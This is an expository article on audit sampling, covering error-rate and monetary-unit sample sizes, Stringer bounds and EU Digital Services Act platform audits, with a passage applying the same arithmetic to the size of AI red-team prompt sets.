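# Audit sampling of raw records as a check on accounts produced by AI systems

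## What an audit sample tests

In audit sampling, an auditor draws a small number of items from a large body of records, tests each one against evidence, and uses the results to reach a conclusion about all the records. Accountants developed the method for company finances, but it works on any summary compiled from many separate entries. An AI system's report on its own work is such a summary when it is compiled from a log of individual actions.

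In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 2315* defines sampling as applying an audit procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in a balance or class of transactions to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. The international counterpart is ISA 530, which New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) reissued in 2026 as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling*.

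Before the twentieth century, many auditors examined every transaction of the year, according to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide for practitioners from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Then American companies became too large for this method. The PCAOB still justifies sampling by arguing that an auditor may accept some uncertainty when examining everything would take more time and money than the possible mistakes warrant. Otherwise, the auditor must examine everything.

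### 200,000 invoices and time for 60

If a company paid 200,000 supplier invoices last year, one person would need more than sixteen working years to check them all at ten minutes each. An auditor with about ten hours could check 60.

The company's financial statements are an *account*, a summary compiled from records. Each invoice is a *raw record*, an entry or document made for a single event. The company is the *record-keeper* because it wrote or collected these records and holds them. The 200,000 invoices are the *population*, the full list that the auditor samples from and draws a conclusion about.

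If a company requires a manager to approve every invoice before payment, a sampled invoice without an approval is a *deviation*, an item that fails the test. The auditor has to define the deviation narrowly before starting. If the rule instead requires a "Paid" stamp on each paid invoice, the AICPA would accept "a paid invoice without the stamp" as a definition but not "lack of effective cancellation", because no company rule mentions effective cancellation. The definition can also be looser than the rule. If a company requires four signatures but the auditor thinks one is enough to make the control work, the absence of the other three need not count as a deviation.

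Under both the American and the international standard, the auditor should ordinarily count a missing invoice as a deviation, unless another procedure can establish whether it is one. If missing invoices were not counted, a record-keeper could improve its results by discarding its worst documents.

Before drawing the sample, the auditor also sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest rate of failure they would accept. At 5 percent, the auditor would accept up to 10,000 unapproved invoices out of the 200,000. In the PCAOB's example of this case, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5 percent is acceptably low if 60 items show no deviations, and too high if they show two or more. The PCAOB leaves the case of exactly one deviation to professional judgment.

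The sample is 60 invoices because, if 10,000 of the invoices really did lack approval, 60 random draws would miss all of them a little less than 5 percent of the time. The method would therefore expose such a population about 95 percent of the time. This is its *confidence level*, the probability that it would expose a population at or beyond the tolerable limit if the examiner recognises every bad item drawn. The confidence level is not the probability that this company's invoices are in order, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. The next section gives the arithmetic and explains why the total of 200,000 hardly affects it.

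Auditors often state the same quantity the other way round, as a risk. A 10 percent risk is a 90 percent confidence level.

### How often, and how much

The approval test measures only how often the company broke its own rule. Auditors call this a *test of controls*, and they call the sampling it uses *attributes sampling*. Every deviation counts the same, whether the invoice was for $40 or $400,000.

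The rate of deviations from a control is of limited use to someone who wants to know whether the total is right. As the PCAOB points out, a payment that shows no sign of approval may still be genuine, authorised and correctly entered, so the rate of wrong amounts is ordinarily lower than the rate of deviations. An amount can also be wrong without a deviation, as when a manager signs an invoice for the wrong sum.

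To check amounts of money, the auditor needs a different test, a *substantive test of details*, and usually a different kind of sampling, *variables sampling*. The auditor compares the recorded amount of each sampled item with the amount the evidence supports, and the difference is the *misstatement*. If the books show an invoice at $1,200 and the supplier charged $1,000, the item is overstated by $200. The limit is the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total misstatement the auditor can accept in that population.

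The auditor projects the misstatements found in the sample to estimate the total misstatement. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 among the 50 items drawn. Since the sample is one twentieth of the list, the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor compares the projection with the tolerable misstatement and leaves a margin, because a different 50 items would have given a different figure. If a $1 million balance has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, the auditor can be reasonably confident that the actual misstatement is within that limit when the projection is $10,000, but not when it is just under $50,000.

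The amount of misstatement is harder to estimate from a sample than the rate of rule-breaking, partly because most items contain no misstatement. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the field, reports data from 55 audits of receivables (money that customers owe) in which the median share of wrong items was 2.4 percent. At that rate, a sample of 60 items would contain one or two errors on average. In 26 audits of inventory, the median was 15.4 percent. Both figures are probably high, because the researchers chose data sets with enough errors to study. An estimate of total misstatement based on one or two errors is unreliable, so auditors have had to devise special methods for it.

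The AICPA notes that an auditor generally starts with a figure the client has already produced and checks whether it is substantially correct. An opinion pollster, by contrast, uses a sample to estimate something unknown. The auditor's approach carries over from both tests to any other use of the technique. Auditors also rarely rely on the sample alone, and consider its result alongside evidence from other procedures.

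### Statistical and nonstatistical samples

The XRB defines sampling as *statistical* only if the auditor selects the items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results, including to measure the risk that comes from sampling. All other sampling is *nonstatistical*, regardless of the number of items, so drawing 60 invoices does not by itself justify a claim of 95 percent confidence. The AICPA classifies the work as nonstatistical even when the auditor draws a rigorously random sample, if the auditor then judges the results by experience.

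Standard-setters accept both statistical and nonstatistical sampling. Statistical sampling costs more in training and design, and it is hard to apply to some populations, such as warehouse stock without a usable numbered list. The PCAOB holds that either approach can provide sufficient evidence, and expects a properly applied nonstatistical sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger.

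Judgment alone, however, has a poor record of consistency. In 1955 the institute that later became the AICPA published audit programs that several accountants had drawn up for the same case. Their views on how much to sample showed "no clear-cut pattern". A confidence level requires a random draw and a calculation, so someone judging another person's check can treat a percentage reported without them as unsupported.

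### The direction of the test

So far the auditor has started from the company's list of paid invoices and looked for the documents behind each entry. This finds entries that should not be there. If someone has entered a payment to a nonexistent supplier and the auditor draws it in the sample, there should be no order or delivery note to support it.

Suppose instead that the company received 5,000 invoices in December and entered none of them, so that its debts would look smaller at the year's end. A sample drawn from the ledger (the book of recorded entries) cannot include any of these invoices, whatever its size. Even an auditor who checked every entry in the ledger would find them all correct.

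According to the PCAOB, sampling recorded items cannot detect an understatement caused by omitted items. The auditor has to start from a source that would include the omitted items. To look for unrecorded debts, the auditor can sample payments made after the year's end and check whether each debt already existed and was in the books. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can sample shipping documents and trace each shipment to an entry. The IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2017), the Irish text of the international standard on audit evidence, lists other starting points for unrecorded debts: unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, and goods-received reports that match no invoice.

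The direction that matters more depends on what is being tested. One study covered in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* found that errors in receivables tend to be overstatements, while errors in purchases and in accounts payable (what the company owes its suppliers) tend to be understatements. A ledger sample can catch a debt that the company entered at too low a figure, but not one it never entered.

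An audit sample supports conclusions only about the records it was drawn from. An auditor who wants to test a year's payment vouchers may draw a sample from a filing cabinet. If someone has removed vouchers from the cabinet or added some from another year, the sample no longer represents all of that year's vouchers. The AICPA gives this example and suggests drawing from a controlled source instead, such as a register that the auditor has reconciled with the cheques issued. Under ISA 530, auditors should likewise obtain evidence that the population is complete before relying on a sample from it.

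Some filing systems let an auditor trace only from the voucher back to the purchase order, so an auditor who starts from the order may be unable to find the payment. A test for omissions is also limited to the items on its starting list. Shipping documents are usually the company's own papers, and if the company destroyed the shipping document along with the sales entry, the auditor will miss the sale whichever set of records they start from. A supplier's statement is a better starting point, provided that it reaches the auditor unaltered, because it is an *independent record*, one written by a party that the record-keeper does not control.

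### What the confidence level leaves out

An auditor who checks 60 invoices out of 200,000 may happen to draw an unrepresentative sample. The PCAOB defines *sampling risk* as the possibility that the auditor's conclusion from the sample differs from the one they would have reached by applying the same test in the same way to every item. The sample may look clean when the population is bad, or bad when the population is acceptable. A false alarm mostly leads to extra work, since further checks would ordinarily correct it. Missing a real problem is more serious because it can lead the auditor to give a clean opinion on a wrong account. Both errors become less likely as the sample grows, and checking all 200,000 invoices eliminates sampling risk.

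*Nonsampling risk* is the risk of a wrong conclusion that would remain even if the auditor examined every item. It includes choosing a test that cannot answer the question. For example, auditors often ask a company's customers for *confirmation*, a direct reply from an outside party about a balance or transaction, but writing to the customers on the company's list will not reveal customers missing from it. Nonsampling risk also includes examining a bad item and failing to recognise it, through haste or ignorance, or because the document is a good forgery, as in the audits of Parmalat and Wirecard.

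The confidence level covers only sampling risk. When an auditor reports 95 percent confidence, the remaining 5 percent is the chance that the sample misrepresents the records. It does not include nonsampling risk, such as the auditor using the wrong test or failing to recognise a forgery. The AICPA warned in 1983, "No sampling method will allow the auditor to measure the nonsampling risk."

According to AS 2315, auditors can make this second risk negligible through adequate planning and supervision and "proper conduct of a firm's audit". The quoted wording applies from 15 December 2026. It comes from an amendment that the PCAOB (2024) adopted together with new rules on quality control inside audit firms. The amendment removes a reference to a withdrawn standard without changing the substance. The Securities and Exchange Commission gave final approval to the quality-control rules in November,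 as Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

A good deal rests on the word "negligible". In an appendix the PCAOB offers a model for planning a test of amounts, in which the overall risk of missing a serious misstatement is a product of four terms:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

Here AR is the overall audit risk, IR the risk that the misstatement arises, CR the risk that the company's controls fail to stop it, AP the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it, and TD the risk that the sample misses it. If AR is 5 percent, IR 100 percent, CR 50 percent and AP 30 percent, then TD is 33 percent, so an auditor with that much other evidence could use a sample at only 67 percent confidence. But the calculation leaves out nonsampling risk, which is assumed in a footnote to be negligible because of the audit firm's quality controls.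 If it is not negligible, the true overall risk exceeds 5 percent by an unmeasured amount.

The PCAOB's inspections give reason to doubt the assumption that planning and supervision keep nonsampling risk close to zero. In about 40 percent of the audits of listed companies that its inspectors reviewed for 2022, they found at least one point on which the auditor had not obtained enough appropriate evidence for the opinion. That share was 11 percentage points higher than in 2020. Such a finding does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong, and some of the shortfalls may have been in the amount of evidence rather than in how well anyone read it. Still, planning and supervision had failed to prevent a serious gap in each of these audits.

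## How many records to check for an error rate

Attributes sampling estimates how often a company broke its own rule. It is based on a short calculation of the chance that a random sample looks clean even though the population is bad.

Suppose that 5 percent of a company's invoices lack approval. If the auditor draws one at random, it has a 95 percent chance of being in order. Two draws both miss the unapproved invoices with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, and 60 draws all miss them with probability 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent. In general, if p is the share of bad records and n the number of draws, the chance that every draw misses is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants this chance to be no greater than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

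(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 percent confidence and a tolerable deviation rate of 5 percent, the sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. For a tolerable rate of 1 percent, it is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Both figures hold only if the items are drawn at random, the sample contains no deviations, and the auditor recognises every deviation.

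For 95 percent confidence, n is about 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The auditor therefore needs about 60 items for an error rate of 5 percent and 300 for 1 percent. If n items are all clean, the auditor can put the true rate below roughly 3/n with the same confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

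Lowering the tolerable error rate increases the sample size much more than raising the confidence level does. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent increases the sample from 59 items to 90, while lowering the tolerable rate from 5 percent to 1 percent multiplies the sample by five. Published tables can differ slightly from the formula. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), guidance from the inspector general of the US housing department, sets a minimum of 65 items where the formula gives 59, partly because of rounding.

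### What one or two deviations do to the result

Once the sample is complete, the auditor can run the calculation in reverse to find the *upper limit*, the highest true rate that the result leaves open at the chosen confidence level. In the PCAOB's example of 60 items with no deviations, the upper limit is the rate at which 60 draws would all miss exactly 5 percent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.87 percent

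This is just under the tolerable rate of 5 percent, so the clean sample passes.

If the sample contains one deviation, the auditor adds the chance of drawing exactly one to the chance of drawing none and solves (1 − p)^60 + 60p(1 − p)^59 = 0.05 for p. The upper limit is 7.7 percent, according to the AICPA's tables. With two deviations it is 10.2 percent, about twice the tolerable rate.

An auditor who accepted two deviations in 60 would often pass a population at the 5 percent limit, even though the sample rate is only 3.3 percent and the PCAOB calls the sample rate the auditor's best estimate of the population rate. A population with a true rate of 5 percent would produce two or fewer deviations in 60 draws about 42 percent of the time. It would produce one or none about 19 percent of the time, so a single deviation, which the PCAOB leaves to judgment, supports about 81 percent confidence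 that the true rate is below 5 percent. An auditor with strong evidence from elsewhere might accept that level of confidence.

The auditor also has to ask why each deviation occurred. A deviation counts the same whether a clerk misunderstood the rule or deliberately evaded it, but under the PCAOB's standard, deliberate evasion ordinarily requires the auditor to consider more broadly what else may be wrong.

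### Allowing for some deviations in advance

A plan that permits no deviations will reject many acceptable populations. If 1 percent of invoices lack approval, which is a fifth of the tolerable rate, a sample of 59 will contain at least one unapproved invoice about 45 percent of the time.

An auditor who expects a few deviations can reduce these false alarms by planning a larger sample that can contain some deviations and still pass. For a 5 percent tolerable rate at 95 percent confidence, the AICPA gives a sample of 93 items if the auditor expects a rate of 1 percent, and the sample passes with at most one deviation. The chance of rejecting a population whose true rate is 1 percent then falls to about 24 percent. If the auditor expects 2 percent, the sample is 181 items and may contain four deviations. At 3 percent it is 361 items, a size that the AICPA includes for illustration without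 suggesting that it would be worth the cost. The closer the expected rate is to the tolerable rate, the more items it takes to tell them apart. If the auditor expects a rate at or above the tolerable rate, the AICPA advises against relying on the control, and the auditor generally skips the test.

The auditor can also sample in stages. In one of the AICPA's plans, for a 5 percent tolerable rate at 90 percent confidence, the auditor first checks 50 items. The control passes if the auditor finds no deviations and fails if there are four. If there are one, two or three, the auditor draws another 51 items and applies the next stage's limits, up to a total of 203. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, the auditor examines 65 items on average, compared with 77 under a fixed plan that allows one deviation.

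The first stage has 50 items, although a fixed sample with no deviations would need only 45. The five extra items compensate for the additional chances to pass in later stages. If an auditor planned for 45 items, found a deviation and then kept drawing until the rate looked acceptable, they could no longer claim 90 percent confidence.

### Why a million records need no more than 10,000

The formula does not include the total number of records. It assumes every draw has the same chance of picking a bad one, as if the auditor put each invoice back before drawing the next. In practice, auditors do not check the same invoice twice, so the exact calculation is slightly different.

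Let N be the number of records and K the number of bad ones. The first draw misses with probability (N − K)/N. If it does miss, one good record has gone, and the second draw misses with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1). The chance that all n draws miss is the product:

(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the *hypergeometric* calculation. After the auditor draws i good records, the next term equals 1 − K/(N − i). Since N − i is at most N, this term is at most 1 − K/N, which is 1 − p. The product of the n terms is therefore at most (1 − p)^n. A sample large enough under the simple formula is thus large enough for a population of any size with the same share of bad records. At 95 percent confidence and a 5 percent tolerable rate, the auditor never needs more than 59 records.

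In a small population the auditor needs fewer:

| Records | Bad records at 5 percent | Items to check | Share of records checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 45 | 45% |
| 500 | 25 | 56 | 11.2% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 59 | 0.59% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 59 | 0.0059% |

The chance of drawing a bad invoice depends on the proportion of bad invoices left, which starts at one in twenty in every row. Population size matters only to the extent that removing good invoices raises that proportion. After 45 clean draws from 100 invoices, the five bad ones are among the remaining 55, so the next draw has a 9.1 percent chance of finding one. After 59 clean draws from a million, the chance has risen from 5 percent to 5.0003 percent.

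The PCAOB says that in tests of amounts, the number of items in the population has "[v]irtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small." The AICPA reaches the same conclusion for tests of controls and suggests treating any population of more than 5,000 as infinite.

Rules that set the sample as a percentage of the population therefore check too few records in small populations and too many in large ones. If five records in 100 are bad, an auditor following a 10 percent rule would check 10 and miss all five bad ones 58 percent of the time. With a million records and the same error rate, the auditor would check 100,000, although 59 would be enough for 95 percent confidence of finding at least one bad record. HUD OIG's minimum for populations of 100 to 199 is also low, at 20 items. If five records in 100 are bad, a sample of 20 misses them all 32 percent of the time, so the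 confidence is 68 percent instead of 95.

The size of the population determines how many bad records a given rate represents. An error rate of five percent means 10,000 bad invoices in a population of 200,000 and 50,000 in a population of a million. Someone who can tolerate only a fixed number of bad records therefore needs a larger sample when the population is larger. To rule out ten or more unapproved invoices among 200,000 at 95 percent confidence, an auditor would have to check about 52,000.

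### Rare and ruinous records

Suppose that a single invoice among the 200,000 could ruin the company. A sample of 60 has a 0.03 percent chance of including it. The auditor would need to check 190,000 invoices to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A clean sample of ordinary size can rule out only error rates far higher than one in 200,000.

Auditors can partly avoid this problem by examining all of the most important items instead of sampling them. The PCAOB tells them to examine every item for which they cannot justify any sampling risk, such as one that could be misstated by enough to reach the tolerable misstatement on its own, and to sample only from the rest. In an example from the AICPA, a company has bought $2 million of equipment and other fixed assets. Five purchases account for $1.6 million, so the auditor examines all five and then considers whether to sample the other 400.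 Weighting a sample by money applies the same idea to a whole list by making larger amounts more likely to be selected. But the auditor has to be able to tell from the list which records are important, and a small payment that conceals a bribe may look like any other small payment.

If nothing marks the dangerous records in advance, a tenfold drop in their rate requires a tenfold larger sample. Kaur calculated what this means for AI red-team test sets, collections of prompts that testers use to try to provoke a model into harmful output. Each prompt serves as a sampled item and each harmful response as a deviation. To keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5 percent, testers need these numbers of prompts:

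| True rate of harmful responses | Prompts needed, all with harmless responses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The eight widely used test sets that Kaur reviewed contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to detect a harm rate of 1 percent, but none is large enough to detect a rate of 0.1 percent. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, and a model that responds harmfully once in a thousand times would give no harmful responses on it 59 percent of the time. A clean result on 520 prompts supports only the claim that the rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. This comparison considers only size, since two of the eight sets do not try to provoke harmful responses. Kaur does not dismiss such tests, which can be adequate for common harms. For very rare harms, developers need another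 kind of evidence, because no affordable test set would be large enough.

These figures also assume that the items are independent, but test sets often contain families of similar prompts written from one template. If each family has ten prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, too few to check for even a 1 percent error rate. The same problem arises when an auditor takes all the invoices from a few days. The AICPA treats all the vouchers from three of 250 business days as a sample of three, which it considers generally inadequate.

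### Which records and which months

A sample supports conclusions only about the records it was drawn from. Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts is therefore not evidence about the harm rate among real users' requests, unless there is some reason to think the test prompts and real requests are alike. With company records, the conclusions are often limited to particular dates and places.

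An auditor who draws 59 invoices from January to October and finds no deviations learns nothing from them about November and December. If the manager who approves invoices left in November and nobody took over, the auditor would not see it in the sample. The PCAOB says the auditor should ideally use a method that can select items from the entire period. This is possible even if the work begins before the year has ended. In the AICPA's example, a company has issued invoices 1 to 10,000 in ten months, and the auditor expects another 2,500. The auditor draws random numbers between 1 and 12,500, checks the invoices that already exist, and checks the rest once they are issued.

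A sample from a whole company also doesn't support conclusions about its separate parts. With twenty branches of equal size, 59 items would include about three from each. If one branch ignored the approval rule completely and the others followed it, the company-wide error rate would be only 5 percent. HUD OIG therefore tells auditors to treat locations with significantly different controls as separate populations, each with its own sample.

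### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Attributes sampling is now also used in audits of online platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year, covering matters such as how they handle illegal content and whether they show targeted advertising to minors.

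*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. It requires auditors to reach their conclusions with a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence, but gives no percentage. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right?* that auditors must also use a representative sample and justify its size and method in the audit report.

Sekwenz and colleagues compared the first round of reports. The accounting firm EY, which audited platforms including Facebook, Instagram, Google's services and Snapchat, used attributes sampling and published its sample sizes. It checked 25 items from populations of more than 250. If it found a deviation, which it called an exception, it tested at least 15 more.

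According to the AICPA's tables, if a sample of 25 items contains no errors, the error rate in the population could still be as high as 11.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A platform that handled a million notices of illegal content in a year could then have mishandled up to 113,000 of them. HUD OIG accepts samples of 25 from large populations only for matters of low importance, at 90 percent confidence and a 10 percent tolerable error rate. EY had evidence besides its samples, so its overall confidence may have been higher, but a sample of 25 adds little to it.

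The extension does not quite restore the original standard if EY then accepts a control with one deviation in 40 items. The upper limit for that result, 11.4 percent, appears to meet the standard, but the control has had two chances to pass. A population with a true deviation rate of 11.4 percent would pass at one of the two stages about 7 percent of the time, rather than 5 percent.

For populations under 250, EY's rule was to check 10 percent of the items, with a minimum of five. If it checked ten items out of 100 and all ten were clean, as many as 24 of the 100 could still be bad at 95 percent confidence.

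A reader can work these limits out from EY's numbers, but Sekwenz and colleagues found that EY's reports did not explain which attributes the firm had tested, or which legal requirement or risk each concerned. Without knowing what counted as an exception, a reader cannot tell what an 11.3 percent limit applies to. Other firms disclosed less. KPMG drew random samples and made them larger for riskier controls, but gave less detail about its method. Deloitte referred to mathematical models for setting sample sizes without identifying them, and did not say when it had relied on judgment instead. Its reports also gave too little detail on the types of content sampled, the time frames and the confidence intervals. In its audit of the retailer Zalando, Deloitte reported testing 16 notices. If it found no exceptions among them and the population was large, the upper limit would be 17 percent.

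Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found a similar gap in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform correctly separated minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure and did not describe how they had checked. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may contain more detail, but nobody outside the platforms and the regulators can use it to assess the sample.

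Covering a whole period is harder here than in a financial audit, where an invoice approved in March stays approved. A platform may change its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, many times in a year. KPMG acknowledged that it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's recommender system to say whether users' choices had worked properly throughout the period. In its audit of the Google Play app store for the year to 31 May 2025 (Google, 2025), EY warned against projecting its findings to later periods and gave no assurance on the design or operation of the store's algorithms.

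The results have nevertheless become more favourable. KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits, counted 79 percent positive opinions in the second round, up from 72 percent in the first, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. Better compliance or easier tests could explain the change. Solarova and colleagues found that in the first round TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they could not verify something, while other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. The platforms also choose their own auditors. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X replaced its relatively critical auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO.

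## How many records to check for an amount of money

To test a total, auditors often use *monetary-unit sampling*. They draw euros from the recorded amount and examine the item that each drawn euro belongs to. Each draw is a thousand times as likely to select a €40,000 invoice as a €40 one, because the larger invoice contains a thousand times as many euros. *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method* (Lakis and Masiulevičius, 2017) calls this the most widely used statistical method in auditing, but it also cites a 2007 survey in which only 5.3 percent of Lithuanian auditors used statistical sampling at all.

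Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it €50 million on several thousand invoices, none larger than €500,000. The auditor can tolerate an overstatement of €1.5 million, or 3 percent of the total. An overstatement of that size is hardest to find when it is concentrated in as few euros as possible, with 3 percent of the recorded euros wholly false and the rest correct. In that case, as with unapproved invoices, the probability that n randomly drawn euros include no false ones is 0.97^n.

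Auditors usually replace 0.97^n with the approximation e^(−0.03n). For 95 percent confidence this has to equal 0.05, which makes 0.03n equal to 3.00. This 3.00 is the *reliability factor*, the number of false euros that the sample would contain on average if the misstatement were exactly at the tolerable limit. The sample size is therefore:

n = book value × reliability factor / tolerable misstatement

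n = €50,000,000 × 3.00 / €1,500,000 = 100

The exact formula gives 99. At 99 percent confidence, the factor is 4.61 and the sample is 154 items. At 50 percent confidence, the factor is 0.7 and the sample is 24 items.

### Drawing the euros

Dividing the book value by the sample size gives an interval of €500,000. The auditor lists the invoices with a running total, picks a random starting point within the first €500,000, and selects that euro and every 500,000th euro after it. If the starting point is €217,400, the next selected euros are number 717,400, number 1,217,400 and so on. The list might begin like this:

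| Invoice | Recorded amount | Running total | Chance of selection | Selected euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €90,000 | €90,000 | 18% | none |
| B | €140,000 | €230,000 | 28% | 217,400 |
| C | €12,000 | €242,000 | 2.4% | none |
| D | €460,000 | €702,000 | 92% | none |
| E | €40,000 | €742,000 | 8% | 717,400 |

The auditor examines invoices B and E in full, not just the selected euro in each. Invoice D was not selected, despite its size. An invoice larger than the interval would always be selected, because it cannot fit between two selected euros. Auditors examine all such invoices separately.

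### One overstated invoice

Suppose that 99 of the 100 sampled invoices are correct, but the customer on invoice E owes €30,000 instead of the recorded €40,000. The overstatement is 25 percent of the recorded amount. Auditors call this fraction the *taint*. Since the selected euro represents an interval of €500,000, the auditor applies the taint to the whole interval:

25% × €500,000 = €125,000

This is the projected misstatement, the auditor's best estimate for all €50 million. It is only a twelfth of the tolerable misstatement, but the auditor also calculates an upper limit to allow for sampling risk.

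If all 100 invoices had been correct, the upper limit would have been 3.00 × €500,000, or €1.5 million. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, a guide to auditing software, calls this amount the *basic precision*. For each overstatement found, the auditor adds the taint times the interval times an allowance for sampling risk. The allowance for the first error is 1.75, because the reliability factor rises from 3.00 for a sample with no errors to about 4.75 for a sample with one. The upper limit is:

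€1,500,000 + 25% × €500,000 × 1.75 = €1,718,750

The limit of €1.72 million exceeds the tolerable €1.5 million, so the sample fails. Any overstatement would have made it fail, because even a clean sample of 100 gives a limit that only just meets the tolerable amount. If invoice E had been wrong by just €400, a taint of 1 percent, the limit would still have risen by €8,750.

A failed comparison here shows only that 100 items are too few to rule out a misstatement of €1.5 million. The best estimate is still €125,000, so HighBond's description of a failing balance as "probably materially misstated" is too strong. The guide also describes a passing result as a 95 percent probability that the actual misstatement is below the limit, which is not what a confidence level means.

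### Planning for some misstatement

As in a test of controls, most real books would fail a plan that allows no errors in the sample. In the receivables data in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, wrong items made up a median of 2.4 percent of the items but 4.0 percent of the money, because larger items were more likely to be wrong. At 4.0 percent, a sample of 100 individual euros would include at least one from a wrong item 98 percent of the time, and at 2.0 percent it would do so 87 percent of the time.

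Auditors therefore enlarge the sample to allow for the misstatement they expect. Lakis and Masiulevičius give the formula:

n = book value × reliability factor / (tolerable misstatement − expected misstatement × expansion factor)

The expansion factor allows for the extra sampling risk that comes with errors. Auditors' tables commonly give 1.6 for 95 percent confidence. If the auditor had expected a misstatement of €125,000, the sample would have been 116 items and the interval about €431,000. With the same 25 percent taint, the upper limit would have been €1.48 million, and the sample would have passed. An auditor who expects a misstatement of €500,000 needs 215 items.

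Auditors set the expected figure by judgment, usually based on earlier audits and on what has changed at the company since. If it is too low, the sample may be too small to support any conclusion, and if it is too high, the auditor wastes effort. Lakis and Masiulevičius point out that auditors often lack the information to set the figure well.

### How other evidence shrinks the sample

The sample can also be smaller than 100 if the auditor has other reasons to trust the total. The planning model in the PCAOB's standard, rearranged, gives the risk that the auditor can accept from the sample:

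TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

In the standard's example, this gives:

TD = 0.05 / (1.00 × 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.33

At a risk of 33 percent the reliability factor drops to 1.11, and the auditor of the €50 million can check 37 invoices instead of 100. Other entries in the PCAOB's table give these sample sizes, if the auditor expects no misstatement:

| Controls miss it (CR) | Other procedures miss it (AP) | Acceptable risk from the sample (TD) | Invoices to check |
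|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 100 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 77 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 54 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 37 |
| 30% | 30% | 55% | 20 |

If the auditor sets CR at 10 percent and AP at 30 percent, their product is already below 5 percent, and the PCAOB says the test of details may not be necessary.

These savings depend on percentages that the auditor estimated by judgment. If the controls in the standard's example are useless, the overall risk is 10 percent instead of 5. If the other procedures are useless as well, it is 33 percent, because only the check of the 37 invoices remains. The PCAOB does not present the model as a complete formula. The model assumes that the risks are independent and that nonsampling risk is negligible. Independence is doubtful when one person can defeat several safeguards. For example, a finance director who overrides the approval of invoices may also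 supply the sales figures that the auditor compares with earlier years.

### The Stringer bound

The upper limit of €1.72 million is a *Stringer bound*. When a sample contains several overstatements, the auditor ranks them by taint and gives the largest taint the largest allowance. At 95 percent confidence, the allowances are 1.75 for the first, 1.55 for the second and 1.46 for the third. If a second invoice in the example had a taint of 10 percent, it would add 10% × €500,000 × 1.55, or €77,500, and raise the limit to about €1.80 million.

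Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells presented the method in 1963, after developing it with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan. A. van Heerden had published a similar procedure in 1961, but American accountants were slow to learn of it. Both methods address a problem that ordinary survey statistics cannot solve. A pollster calculates the margin of error from how much the answers in the sample vary. If an auditor's sample contains no misstatements, the errors do not vary, so the same calculation gives a margin of zero, even though the unchecked records may contain misstatements.

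The usual 95 percent interval remains unreliable when a sample contains a few errors. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports a simulation that drew samples of 100 items from a population in which 2 percent of items were overstated. The true misstatement exceeded the upper end of the interval 33 percent of the time, instead of the intended 2.5 percent.

Stringer's method avoids this by starting from error rates, for which exact limits exist, though only for whole numbers of errors. Derks, in the documentation for a piece of auditing software, describes the bound as an interpolation between these limits. A single taint of 25 percent counts as a quarter of an error, so the bound is a quarter of the way from the limit for no errors to the limit for one.

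No one derived this interpolation from theory. In simulations the bound has generally reached at least its stated confidence, and often much more. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, cite their own earlier proof that the bound reaches at least its stated confidence in large samples, for any confidence level of 50 percent or more. The question was still open for samples of ordinary size when *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) appeared.

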